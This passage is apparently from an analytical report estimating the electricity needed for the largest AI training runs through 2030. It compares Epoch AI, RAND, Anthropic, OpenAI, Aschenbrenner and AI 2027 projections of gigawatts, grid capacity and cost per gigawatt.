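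Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, about $290 million for the cable and installation and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and filling them with Nvidia's racks another $150 billion. Actual spending on fiber may be much higher. Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis has put Microsoft's deals to link its data centers at over $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Those deals cover more than one ring, but even $10 billion would be about 4% of the $240 billion for buildings and racks.

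The power supply is less certain than the network. The 23 plants have 10,031 MW of spare capacity in total, which leaves almost no margin, and each plant's figure is an average over the year. The plant with the most to spare, Rock Springs in Maryland, runs only when local demand peaks and produces about 2% of what it could. The grid needs the plant during those peaks, so the data center would have to use less power then. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could serve 76 GW of new data centers if they cut back for 22 hours a year. It doubts that the 23 plants would be ready to supply so much of their capacity, and uses them to indicate how much power could be found nearby.

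A single campus would still be easier to run. Long links between sites add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save progress, and a developer would need permits and skilled labor in many places. A single campus could also use future training methods that require much more communication between chips. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to seek the largest sites they can get and to distribute a run only when they have to. It cites a Wyoming campus that the data center company Crusoe was building at 1.8 GW, designed so that it could expand to 10 GW.

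Splitting a training run across sites is mainly a way to avoid the slow process of getting one very large power connection. Connection requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months, and even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A developer could use fewer than 23 sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a 10 GW run into ten blocks of about 1 GW each, the size that NextEra's chief executive thought some sites could support.

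### What the US grid could add by 2030

RAND's estimate starts from companies' plans for 151 GW of new grid-connected generating capacity by 2030 and another 149 GW behind the meter, meaning on the customer's own side of the connection. RAND then allowed for projects that would never be finished, plants due to retire and output that can't be relied on at peak times. That left 82 GW, with 33 GW on the grid and 49 GW behind the meter, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026).

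Argus Media's *Texas to lead US power growth for AI* (2025) attributes the 82 GW total to a June 2025 RAND report, so the figure is older than some coverage suggests. RAND supports the grid portion in a commentary (2025), calculating that finishing more of the planned projects could add 26 GW and raise net available capacity from an implied 32 GW to about 58 GW.

AI companies would have to share the 82 GW with each other and with other new users of electricity. An 8 GW run would take about a tenth of it and a 16 GW run about a fifth. Argus Media reports that 84% of the new capacity would be in the territory of ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. If that share applies to the full 82 GW, 13 GW would be left for the rest of the contiguous United States. RAND expected available capacity to fall as old plants retire in PJM, the largest US grid, which includes Northern Virginia. Most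 of the 23 plants in Epoch AI's design are in PJM's territory.

Texas may not have much to spare either. Howland (2026) reports in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* that the consulting firm ICF finds no spare capacity for demand growth in ERCOT or PJM beyond 2027. New plants in Texas would not add spare capacity if new customers took all their output. ERCOT forecast that demand would rise by 51 GW between 2025 and 2030, including 22 GW from data centers.

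Timing could also hold back a run in 2030. S&P Global expects 55 to 65 GW of new gas capacity on the US grid between 2025 and 2030, but expects the shortage to be most severe through 2028 and 2029, when a model due in early 2030 would need its power. Developers may depend less on the grid by then, since SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028, though as of October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

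RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that policy reforms could add 92 to 297 GW to the supply by 2030. Faster grid connections could add 65 to 130 GW, the largest contribution at the low end, and backup and on-site generation could add 11 to 106 GW. The totals are the sums of the low and high estimates for four groups of reforms, so reaching 297 GW would require all four to succeed fully within a few years.

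RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) names the Rockport power plant in Indiana as the most feasible individual site, with an estimated 4.2 GW of firm capacity (power it can deliver when needed) by 2030. That power would go to the grid, so a data center at Rockport could not count on all of it. According to Enerdata, the plant's owner has asked to build only 1.52 GW of new gas generation there, for the summer of 2030. The remaining 2.7 GW would have to come from existing equipment or other projects.

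RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (Arciniegas Rueda et al., 2026) rates most of its 22 candidate sites as having medium potential. Stargate and Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri rank highest. Portsmouth, the site of the planned 10 GW, has only medium potential, which federal investment could raise to high.

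### Which forecasts the supply could meet

Dividing a forecast by Epoch AI's 26% share (33% times 80%) gives the US AI capacity the forecast would require. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer with a tenth of the country's AI capacity.

| Largest run | US AI capacity needed, 33% company share | US AI capacity needed, 10% company share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 15 GW | 50 GW |
| 8 GW | 30 GW | 100 GW |
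| 16 GW | 61 GW | 200 GW |
| 100 GW | 379 GW | 1,250 GW |

A 4 GW run could fit on one exceptional site. It is within Epoch AI's range for a single campus and just under RAND's figure for Rockport, though a developer would need nearly all of Rockport's power. Epoch AI's 6 GW run and RAND's 8 GW run exceed every single-site estimate except the 10 GW ceiling for a local network. For one site to supply that much, plans like those for Portsmouth and Wyoming would have to succeed by 2029. Runs of 6 to 10 GW are much more plausible across several sites.

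A 16 GW training run would have to be distributed across multiple sites. It would also require about 61 GW of AI capacity in the United States, slightly more than the newer forecasts imply, with one company controlling a third of it. A developer with a tenth of US capacity could not reach 16 GW on any of these estimates.

None of these studies supports a 100 GW run by 2030. Such a run would exceed RAND's 82 GW. If RAND's most optimistic reforms added their full 297 GW, new capacity would total 379 GW, just the amount required in the table, and AI would have to take all of it. Epoch AI thought that growth in power supply beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort, even for developers willing to pay. Its estimates cover only the United States, and it noted that China had installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in the previous decade.

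## What AI developers told the US government

Developers know more about their next training runs than outside forecasters do, and Anthropic gave the US government two projections in 2025. In March, it projected that a single frontier model would need about 5 GW by 2027 (Anthropic, 2025). In July, *Build AI in America* (2025) projected 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. At the growth rates in EPRI's forecast, the largest run would reach 5 GW between late 2028 and early 2030. Anthropic's July date for 5 GW is at the early end of that range, and its March date is about a year earlier.

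OpenAI, a White House official and a think tank have also used the figure of 5 GW. Several of these statements seem to be based on OpenAI's own plans, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than independent estimates.

### Anthropic's two projections

Anthropic gave the March figure in a response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas for a national AI plan. It wrote that one frontier model would require "networked computing clusters drawing approximately five gigawatts of power". The figure was part of a forecast of very fast progress, in which AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 GW of additional power for AI by 2027, and asked for faster permits and faster approval of transmission lines.

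The July report describes how the government could speed up the construction of data centers and power plants. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center in 2028, "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential".

The projection for 2027 fell by 60% in four months, and the 5 GW run moved back a year. Anthropic didn't explain the change where it gave the new figures, but construction time may be the reason. Anthropic thought that building a gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years, and developers need most permits before they can start. A site due to operate by 2028 would therefore need those permits by 2026, and a site for 2027 would have needed them in 2025, the year of the March letter.

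In March, Anthropic presented 5 GW as a requirement. In July, it described 5 GW as the power it would use if the country made enough available, and wrote in the same report that the United States was not on track to meet AI's energy needs by 2028. In the report's summary, Anthropic omits the condition about available power and writes that it expects frontier training "to require data centers with 5-gigawatt capacity in 2028", which a reader could easily take for an unconditional forecast.

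Anthropic also changed its description of the hardware, from networked clusters to a data center. A single 5 GW site would match the top of Epoch AI's range for one campus. Anthropic doesn't specify in either passage whether the gigawatts are IT power. If they are, the whole facility would need around 7 GW.

### From one run to 50 GW

In the July report, Anthropic reasoned that a handful of US companies would need capacity similar to its 5 GW run, which implied 20 to 25 GW for all frontier training by 2028 (four or five companies at 5 GW each). It added that many people expected inference to use roughly as much power as training, or more. Doubling the training figure gives 40 to 50 GW.

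This is close to Anthropic's headline figure of at least 50 GW for US AI in 2028, but Anthropic reached the headline figure by a different route. It started from three outside estimates for that year:

- SemiAnalysis forecast about 80 GW of IT power for AI worldwide, with 56 GW of it in the United States.
- RAND projected 117 GW for AI worldwide.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated 74 to 132 GW for US data centers of all kinds. Anthropic expected AI to use most of this.

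The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and Anthropic concluded that the country would need at least 50 GW to keep pace with global growth. Half of RAND's total would be 58 GW. SemiAnalysis's US figure would rise from 56 to about 73 GW at a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3. Fifty gigawatts is a cautious reading of these estimates. It is also partly a goal, because it is based on the United States keeping its share.

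The RAND report that gave the 117 GW figure also projects that one training run could need up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028, compared with Anthropic's figure of 5 GW. Five runs would need 25 GW in total at Anthropic's figure, but only 5 GW at RAND's.

The 20 to 25 GW figure also depends on every leading company catching up with the largest run in the same year. If one company had a 5 GW data center in 2028 and four others had 2 GW each, frontier training would need 13 GW. The companies might also train at different times, and between runs they could use the chips for experiments or to serve users. The 20 to 25 GW is therefore best read as the capacity of the sites, not the power that training would draw all year.

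Anthropic's March target of 50 GW was for additional power across the industry by 2027, while its July figure, also 50 GW, is for total capacity by 2028. Anthropic's website summary of the March proposals included the 50 GW target but not the 5 GW training run.

### Where the 5 GW figure came from

To support its July projection, Anthropic wrote that leading developers and other experts expected a single state-of-the-art model to require a 5 GW data center by 2028 to 2030. It cited two works from October 2024 for these expectations. If training power grows 2.2x per year and reaches 5 GW in 2030, it would be only about 1 GW in 2028.

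One is DLA Piper's article *Powering AI data centers* (2024). In its only sentence on the subject, the law firm wrote that leading AI companies anticipated data centers needing as much as 5 GW. It didn't name the companies or give a date, and the sentence isn't about training one model. The article is evidence that companies were talking about 5 GW sites, but it doesn't support the rest of Anthropic's claim.

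DLA Piper was probably referring to OpenAI, though it gave no source for its statement. In September 2024, after a White House meeting that DLA Piper's article describes, OpenAI gave officials a paper on the economic benefits of 5 GW data centers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024) covered the paper two weeks before DLA Piper's article appeared.

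OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) is mainly about jobs and economic growth in 12 states. OpenAI estimated from trends in computing demand that a 5 GW campus "would meet the projected requirements" of frontier models. Such a campus would hold 2 million AI chips and cost $100 billion. OpenAI didn't say that one training run would use the whole campus. An OpenAI source told Data Center Dynamics (*Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*) that the figure was "illustrative of the level of scale we and many believe is needed" and not definitive.

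Anthropic's other source is a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. IFP projected that by 2030 the largest clusters would have close to a million AI chips and consume around 5 GW, if enough power was available. It expected these clusters to span several data centers, possibly in different places, whereas Anthropic's sentence refers to a single 5 GW data center.

IFP based its projection on "the current plans of U.S. firms". The 5 GW plan it describes is Microsoft and OpenAI's reported Stargate project, which could arrive as soon as 2028. Epoch AI took the top of its single-campus range from the same project, so its range is not independent evidence for Anthropic's figure.

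IFP also compared the plans with growth in training compute, which it put at about 5x per year. Earlier clusters had grown more slowly than compute because training runs got longer and used more of the chips' theoretical speed. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and the chips reached 33% of their theoretical speed instead of 20%. IFP calculated that perfect use of the chips could reduce the cluster size needed by at most another factor of 2.5, and longer runs by at most a factor of 4.4, since runs longer than about 14 months would not be worthwhile. Together these would offset only 18 months of compute growth at 5x per year.

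IFP extended this growth and estimated that models released in 2030 could require more than a million chips. This is a separate reason to expect very large clusters, but it is weaker evidence that they would need 5 GW. A million chips would use that much only if each needed 5 kilowatts, including overhead. OpenAI's campus works out at 2.5 kilowatts per chip and Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run at about 2.7, so a million chips would need about 2.5 to 2.7 GW at those rates. Larger chips, or a cluster of well over a million, could raise the total to 5 GW.

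When President Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, the White House used the same figure. Tarun Chhabra, a deputy assistant to the president, expected leading developers to seek data centers "with as much as five gigawatts of capacity for training AI models" by around 2028 (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*). The White House had received OpenAI's paper four months earlier, but it had also met with other AI companies, so Chhabra may have been drawing on more than one company's plans.

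These statements are far from independent. OpenAI's plans are the basis for its own paper and much of IFP's projection, and probably for DLA Piper's sentence. Anthropic cited IFP and DLA Piper but wrote that the trajectory also matched its own projections, which makes it the clearest source besides OpenAI. OpenAI's plans were changing by late 2024, when, according to Data Center Dynamics, the company had drifted apart from Microsoft and was turning to a 1 GW data center in Texas.

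### National totals and site requirements

Much of what OpenAI told the government concerns whole industries or sites rather than single training runs. In November 2024 it answered questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* puts expected additions to the North American grid at about 200 GW by 2030, and suggests that AI models may require 100 GW of that. The 100 GW is for all AI models together, and would be enough for 20 of the 5 GW data centers described in the same letter.

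In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the same request from the White House science office as Anthropic, but gave no figure in gigawatts. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked for a law to expand transmission lines and for economic zones with faster permits. In May, Park (2025), the company's head of policy for the United States and Canada, gave the Energy Department a list of site requirements, including at least 300 buildable acres and ample water, but did not specify an amount of power.

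OpenAI made a similar request to Congress after Representative Julie Fedorchak launched a House working group on AI and energy and asked for comments. Its priorities were reliable and affordable energy, secure supply chains and a strong workforce, according to Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025).

In its next letter to the science office, in October, OpenAI proposed that the United States build 100 GW of new energy capacity every year, for all users (Lehane 2025). The United States added 51 GW in 2024, and China added 429 GW. OpenAI also reported nearly 7 GW of its own planned capacity at six Stargate sites, part of a 10 GW commitment. The sites average less than 1.2 GW each, so a 5 GW run would need several of them or one far larger than average.

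Biden's executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), defines a frontier AI data center as one that could be used to develop a model at or near the state of the art within a reasonable time. The definition isn't based on power. The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could operate such data centers by the end of 2027. A later order (Federal Register, 2025) revoked it in July.

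| Statement | Figure | What it covers | Date given for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | 5 GW | One campus | None |
| DLA Piper, October 2024 | Up to 5 GW | Data centers of leading AI companies | None |
| IFP, October 2024 | About 5 GW | The largest clusters | 2030 |
| OpenAI, November 2024 | 100 GW | All AI models together | 2030 |
| Chhabra, January 2025 | Up to 5 GW | Data centers for training | Around 2028 |
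| Anthropic, March 2025 | About 5 GW | One frontier model | 2027 |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | 2 GW, then 5 GW | One training run | 2027, then 2028 |
| Lehane, October 2025 | 100 GW a year | New US energy capacity for all uses | Every year |

Only Anthropic's figures are explicitly for a single model or training run. Chhabra's is for a data center built for training, which a developer could still use to run several smaller jobs at once.

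### Inside knowledge and a request for power

Anthropic's July projection deserves more weight than DLA Piper's sentence or OpenAI's illustrative campus. Anthropic gave a size and a year for what it expected to do itself, which is more specific than a general claim about demand. As a developer, it can also see its own data center contracts, its plans for the next model and unpublished results on how much models improve with scale. It wrote that its internal research, like public data, showed capabilities still growing predictably with compute.

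But Anthropic gave no calculation with either figure, and 5 GW could supply very different amounts of training compute. A 100-day run at 5 GW would provide about 1×10^28 FLOP at the efficiency of Grok 3's hardware, or 2.5×10^28 with the newer chips in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. A 200-day run would double both amounts. Without Anthropic's assumptions, outsiders can't tell whether it lowered the 2027 figure because it expected better chips, longer runs, a smaller model or a shortage of power.

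Anthropic was also asking for help. In March it warned that developers might move abroad or postpone research if the country didn't supply enough power, and a larger estimate of the power needed made that warning more serious. OpenAI wanted faster permits and financial support, and IFP argued for special zones where developers could build power plants more quickly. None of the three stood to lose much if demand turned out lower than they had told officials. Still, Anthropic cut its 2027 projection from 5 GW to 2 GW while continuing to ask for faster permits, which suggests it wasn't simply looking for the largest number.

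The July figure is also compatible with fast growth from the largest training run known at the time, Grok 3, which used 150 MW. If power demand grew 2.9x per year from there, the top of EPRI's range, it would reach 5 GW in mid-2028. The March figure would have required faster growth.

Anthropic's projection stops at 2028 and gives no figure for 2030. If the largest run still used 5 GW in 2030, it would be near the bottom of EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW. If its power kept growing 2.2x per year after 2028, it would reach about 24 GW, well above the range.

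## Essays that forecast clusters of 10 to 100 gigawatts

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series on the future of AI. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecasts a 10 GW training cluster in about 2028, twice the 5 GW that Anthropic projects for that year, and a 100 GW cluster in about 2030. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also includes a figure of 10 GW, but for all of one company's computing.

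### Ten times the power every two years

Aschenbrenner started from the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. He estimated that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year, or tenfold every two years. He called the results "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations".

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
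| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

His growth rate is lower than the 4.2x a year that Epoch AI measured for training compute, but his power forecast is far higher than Epoch AI's. This is because he applied a trend in total compute directly to the size of the cluster, so none of the increase comes from longer runs, and he held the power for each unit of computing constant.

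Aschenbrenner assumes a constant 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. He cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 1,400 watts per H100, including cooling, networking and storage, and rounding that down to 1,000 allows for only a single 1.4x improvement in efficiency. The assumption is too low for the early clusters. GPT-4's cluster drew about 20 MW, twice the figure in his table, and Grok 3's 100,000 H100s drew 110 to 150 MW, compared with the 100 MW his assumption implies. It is too high for 2030 if chips keep getting more efficient at anything like their past rate.

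Aschenbrenner left efficiency gains out of his forecast for two reasons. He thought they would be small once chips used the least precise arithmetic that works, since only slow improvements in manufacturing would remain. He also expected that a breakthrough would mean "the same power expenditure, just bigger OOM compute gains" (an OOM is an order of magnitude).

The second reason doesn't fit well with the table, where the compute trend sets the size of the cluster and the size sets the power. If developers instead bought all the power they could, budgets and power supply would set the gigawatts, and compute would grow faster than 3.2x a year. With better chips, a developer could stay on the trend with less than 100 GW, or use 100 GW and exceed the trend. Epoch AI found a gap of this kind when it studied how large a national AI project could get. Using newer data, it calculated that a data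 center of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated.

His figures are also for clusters, not single runs. He counted the full cost of building a cluster because developers need the cluster for experiments, failed runs and other models as well as the main run. The largest run might therefore draw less than the cluster's full power.

### The case for spending a trillion dollars

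The argument for such spending starts from OpenAI's annualized revenue, which had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. At that pace it would pass $10 billion by early 2025, and Aschenbrenner extended the same doubling to a large technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. A company would reach that figure if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers each paid $100 a month for AI. He expected companies to respond by investing hundreds of billions of dollars each. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so AI that automated even a fraction of their work would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

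If OpenAI's revenue had doubled every six months, it would have reached about $40 billion a year by early 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the actual figure at about $20 billion. Revenue grew very fast, but a forecast that relies on repeated doubling soon overshoots even that growth.

Aschenbrenner expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at about 0.4%. During the 1840s, British investors put a total of about 40% of one year's GDP into railways, equivalent to about $11 trillion for the United States today. But many companies built those railways, and each line could earn money without the others. The railways are therefore better evidence that an industry can spend this much than that one organization could spend $1 trillion on one cluster.

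Aschenbrenner thought national security might lead the government to pay for a project of its own if companies could not. He also wanted the clusters in the United States or in closely allied democracies, because a Middle Eastern host could steal the trained models or seize the data centers. This concern about location would apply to a 5 GW cluster as much as to a 100 GW one.

He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. His forecast of AGI could therefore come true without a 100 GW run. The trillion-dollar cluster might be used to train and run superintelligence, or as a fallback if AGI proved harder than expected.

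Aschenbrenner compared the cluster with all US electricity production. Running at 100 GW for a year, it would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh, or 1,000 GWh), just over 20% of the roughly 4,250 TWh the country produces. If it averaged three-quarters of its peak power, the share would be about 15%. Its share of US generating capacity is smaller, about 8% of 1,300 GW, because most power plants run well below their maximum for much of the year.

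He thought natural gas could supply it. The Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania was already producing enough gas to generate 150 to 250 GW, depending on the type of plant. He estimated that 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. His other figures imply about 1,400 wells with efficient plants and 2,400 with simpler ones, which the same rigs could still drill in less than two years. The plants would cost about $100 billion, and he expected an efficient one to take about two years to build.

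Aschenbrenner's essay is useful for estimating how large a cluster could get if developers kept making each one ten times larger and neither money nor political will stopped them. Its gas calculation shows that fuel would not be the limit. The essay gives much less support for the claim that anyone will build such a cluster by 2030. Aschenbrenner gave no probability for any row of his table and no range around the dates. Investors would also have to be satisfied with each cluster before funding the next, so one disappointing generation of models could delay all the later clusters.

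### Ten gigawatts for a company, under two for a run

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, starts from the supply of chips. It projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading company, modeled on OpenAI, would use 15 to 20% of them and need about 10 GW. All AI data centers together would need about 60 GW, 50 GW of it in the United States.

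Unlike Aschenbrenner, Dean expected efficiency to keep improving, with the power needed per H100-equivalent falling from 1,000 watts for chips made in 2024 to 550 watts for those made in 2027. If it stayed at 1,000 watts, the leading company would need 15 to 20 GW instead of 10.

Only part of that power is for training. Dean allocated 40% of the company's computing to training in 2024 through 2026 and 20% by the end of 2027. By then, research experiments would take 35% and producing synthetic training data 22%. He listed five models and the share of the world's chips each would use. The last two columns below are calculated from those shares and the average power per chip in his industry totals.

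| Model | Training period | H100-equivalents in training | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 240,000 | 0.25 GW |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 650,000 | 0.5 GW |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 1.9 million | 1.4 GW |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 2.3 million | 1.5 GW |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 2.9 million | 1.8 GW |

The largest training run in the scenario therefore draws less than 2 GW, close to the 2 GW that Anthropic projected for 2027. Aschenbrenner's trend would reach about 5 GW by the end of that year. *AI 2027* forecasts smaller training runs but no less dramatic progress in AI, since its leading company has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Power for training levels off because Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue the training of Agent-2, while most of the new chips go to experiments and to running AI researchers.

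Dean's published tables end in 2027. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario about European AI policy, the AI Futures Project's 2025 model put global AI compute at 435 GW in 2030. If the leading company still had 18% of that and used 20% of its share for training, as with Agent-4, the largest run would draw about 16 GW. That is the top of EPRI's range, but the shares could easily change between 2027 and 2030.

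The more recent Europe 2031 gives a lower estimate for the whole industry, about 370 GW, even though its estimate is for a year later, 2031. It describes this as in line with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work. The estimate is lower mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips, which Europe 2031 expects to slow growth from about 2.2x a year to 1.25x by 2031. Aschenbrenner thought chips would be a smaller obstacle than power because a year of leading-edge production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could already fill his trillion-dollar cluster, but that would leave no advanced chips for phones, ordinary computers or any other AI company.

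In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. They found that compute had grown mostly on schedule, "with the possible exception of growth in the largest training run". Their best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little. They also expected growth in training compute to slow. In the scenario, Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 with 4×10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4.

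Their forecasts of AI progress later moved the other way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario, and expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Faster research could bring in money for larger clusters, but it could also let developers get more from their existing clusters.

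Dean's company-wide forecast of 10 GW has held up better than his forecast for training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Dean's 10 GW is not comparable to Aschenbrenner's 10 GW for 2028, which is for a single cluster, because Dean's largest training run uses less than a fifth of that power.

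### What a trillion dollars would buy

At the cost of a real cluster, Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion budget would buy much less than 100 GW. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, made this estimate soon after the first clusters of 100,000 H100s appeared. At $4 billion for 150 MW, the budget buys about 37 GW, or roughly seven data centers of 5 GW each, which would have to train one model together.

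The same comment described three steps to that size, from 150 MW to 1 GW, then 5 GW, then 35 GW. At 18 to 24 months a step, the 35 GW system would arrive in 2029 or 2030 and could train a model with about 3×10^29 FLOP. The steps to 5 and 35 GW depended on new training methods working well enough to start automating jobs.

Other cost estimates support the same conclusion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW and $200 billion of hardware. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, has three scenarios for generative AI in the United States. In the most aggressive, the country adds about 84 GW by 2030 at a cost of $2.35 trillion, which is less power than Aschenbrenner's single cluster for more than twice the money.

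| Estimate | Cost | Power | Cost per GW | Power for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2030 cluster | $1 trillion | 100 GW | $10 billion | 100 GW |
| OpenAI, illustrative campus | $100 billion | 5 GW | $20 billion | 50 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2030 | $200 billion (hardware) | 9 GW | $22 billion | 45 GW |
| Epoch AI, distributed run | $240 billion | 10 GW | $24 billion | 42 GW |
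| LessWrong comment | $4 billion | 150 MW | $27 billion | 37 GW |
| Dean, chips made in 2027 | $15,000 per H100-equivalent | 550 watts each | $27 billion | 37 GW |
| CSIS, most aggressive scenario | $2.35 trillion | 84 GW | $28 billion | 36 GW |

The cost estimates include somewhat different things, but all except Aschenbrenner's are between $20 billion and $28 billion per gigawatt. His is lower because he assumes that computing gets cheaper but not more power-efficient. In his table, an H100-equivalent costs $50,000 in 2022 and about $10,000 in 2030 but needs 1 kilowatt in both years, so the cost of a gigawatt falls from $50 billion to $10 billion. In practice, a new generation of chips usually delivers more computing per watt as well as per dollar, so the cost of a gigawatt doesn't fall nearly as fast.

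A 100 GW cluster would cost $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion at the other rates in the table. Aschenbrenner wrote "$1T+" and described his numbers as very rough, so he may have considered an error of a factor of two or three acceptable. The difference matters more for his comparison with government programs. He puts spending on Apollo and the Manhattan Project at their peaks at about $100 billion a year in today's money, which would pay for only 4 or 5 GW a year at those rates.

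Newer projects may cost even more per gigawatt. OpenAI's Stargate announcements in 2025 covered over $400 billion and nearly 7 GW, or about $57 billion per gigawatt if both figures describe the same equipment. At that price, $1 trillion would buy about 17 GW.

The LessWrong commenter still considered 100 GW reasonable for Aschenbrenner's scenario, because several companies would be building training systems and would need other data centers to serve users. The comment supports 100 GW as a total for the industry, but 37 GW for a single training system.

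### One cluster with a fifth of the world's AI power

Aschenbrenner's forecast for the industry has done well so far. He expected AI worldwide to use power equal to 5% of US electricity production in 2026, or about 24 GW. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was already about 30 GW at full load. For 2028 he expected 20%, or about 97 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that developers will add at least 43 GW in 2027 alone. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed 25 GW, but they counted more than 24 GW at just 40 campuses already in an advanced stage of construction.

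Other forecasters have had to raise their projections. BNEF's projection of US data center demand in 2035 rose about 2.5-fold in 15 months, as James (2026) reports in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Critics who doubted that the industry could grow this fast have been wrong more often than Aschenbrenner.

The 100 GW forecast also depends on the largest cluster taking a rapidly growing share of the world's AI power. In Aschenbrenner's tables, that share is 1 to 2% in 2024, about 10% in 2028 and about 20% in 2030. He expected it to grow because a few leading labs would replace the many companies then building large clusters. But he also expected most chips to go to inference, and noted that Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters.

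Construction plans point to many moderately sized sites. The 40 campuses in *Datacenters 2027* average about 600 MW each. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW. One 100 GW cluster would need about twice that capacity. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the task would be much easier if developers could spread training over 100 locations, which would make each site 1 GW.

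Gas plants have also become harder to build. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with identifying power early as the main constraint and with foreseeing the turn to natural gas. But Dubach also reports that waiting times for the largest turbines have reached six years, compared with the two years Aschenbrenner allowed for building a whole plant. A developer who joined a six-year queue in 2026 would get the turbine in 2032.

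In October 2025 another LessWrong comment argued that 5 GW training systems probably won't exist by the end of 2028. Power for the largest systems had been growing about sixfold every two years, from 22 MW in 2022 to 150 MW in 2024 and an expected 900 MW in 2026. At that rate it would reach about 5 GW in 2028, but the commenter predicted about 2 GW. They treated the 7 GW that OpenAI had announced as a loose upper limit on what the company would build over three years, and expected most of that to go to inference and smaller experiments. They also took the lack of larger individual sites as a sign that no company was planning a 5 GW run.

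The upper limit now looks too low, given OpenAI's forecast of more than 10 GW in 2027. The prediction of 2 GW looks more accurate, at least for individual sites. In Epoch AI's data on frontier data centers, the largest sites planned for the first half of 2028 are Meta's Hyperion at 1.7 GW, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic at 1.9 GW and Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin at 2.3 GW. A developer would need more than four sites the size of Fairwater, all training one model, to reach the 10 GW that Aschenbrenner forecast for that year.

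## What had been built and trained by late 2026

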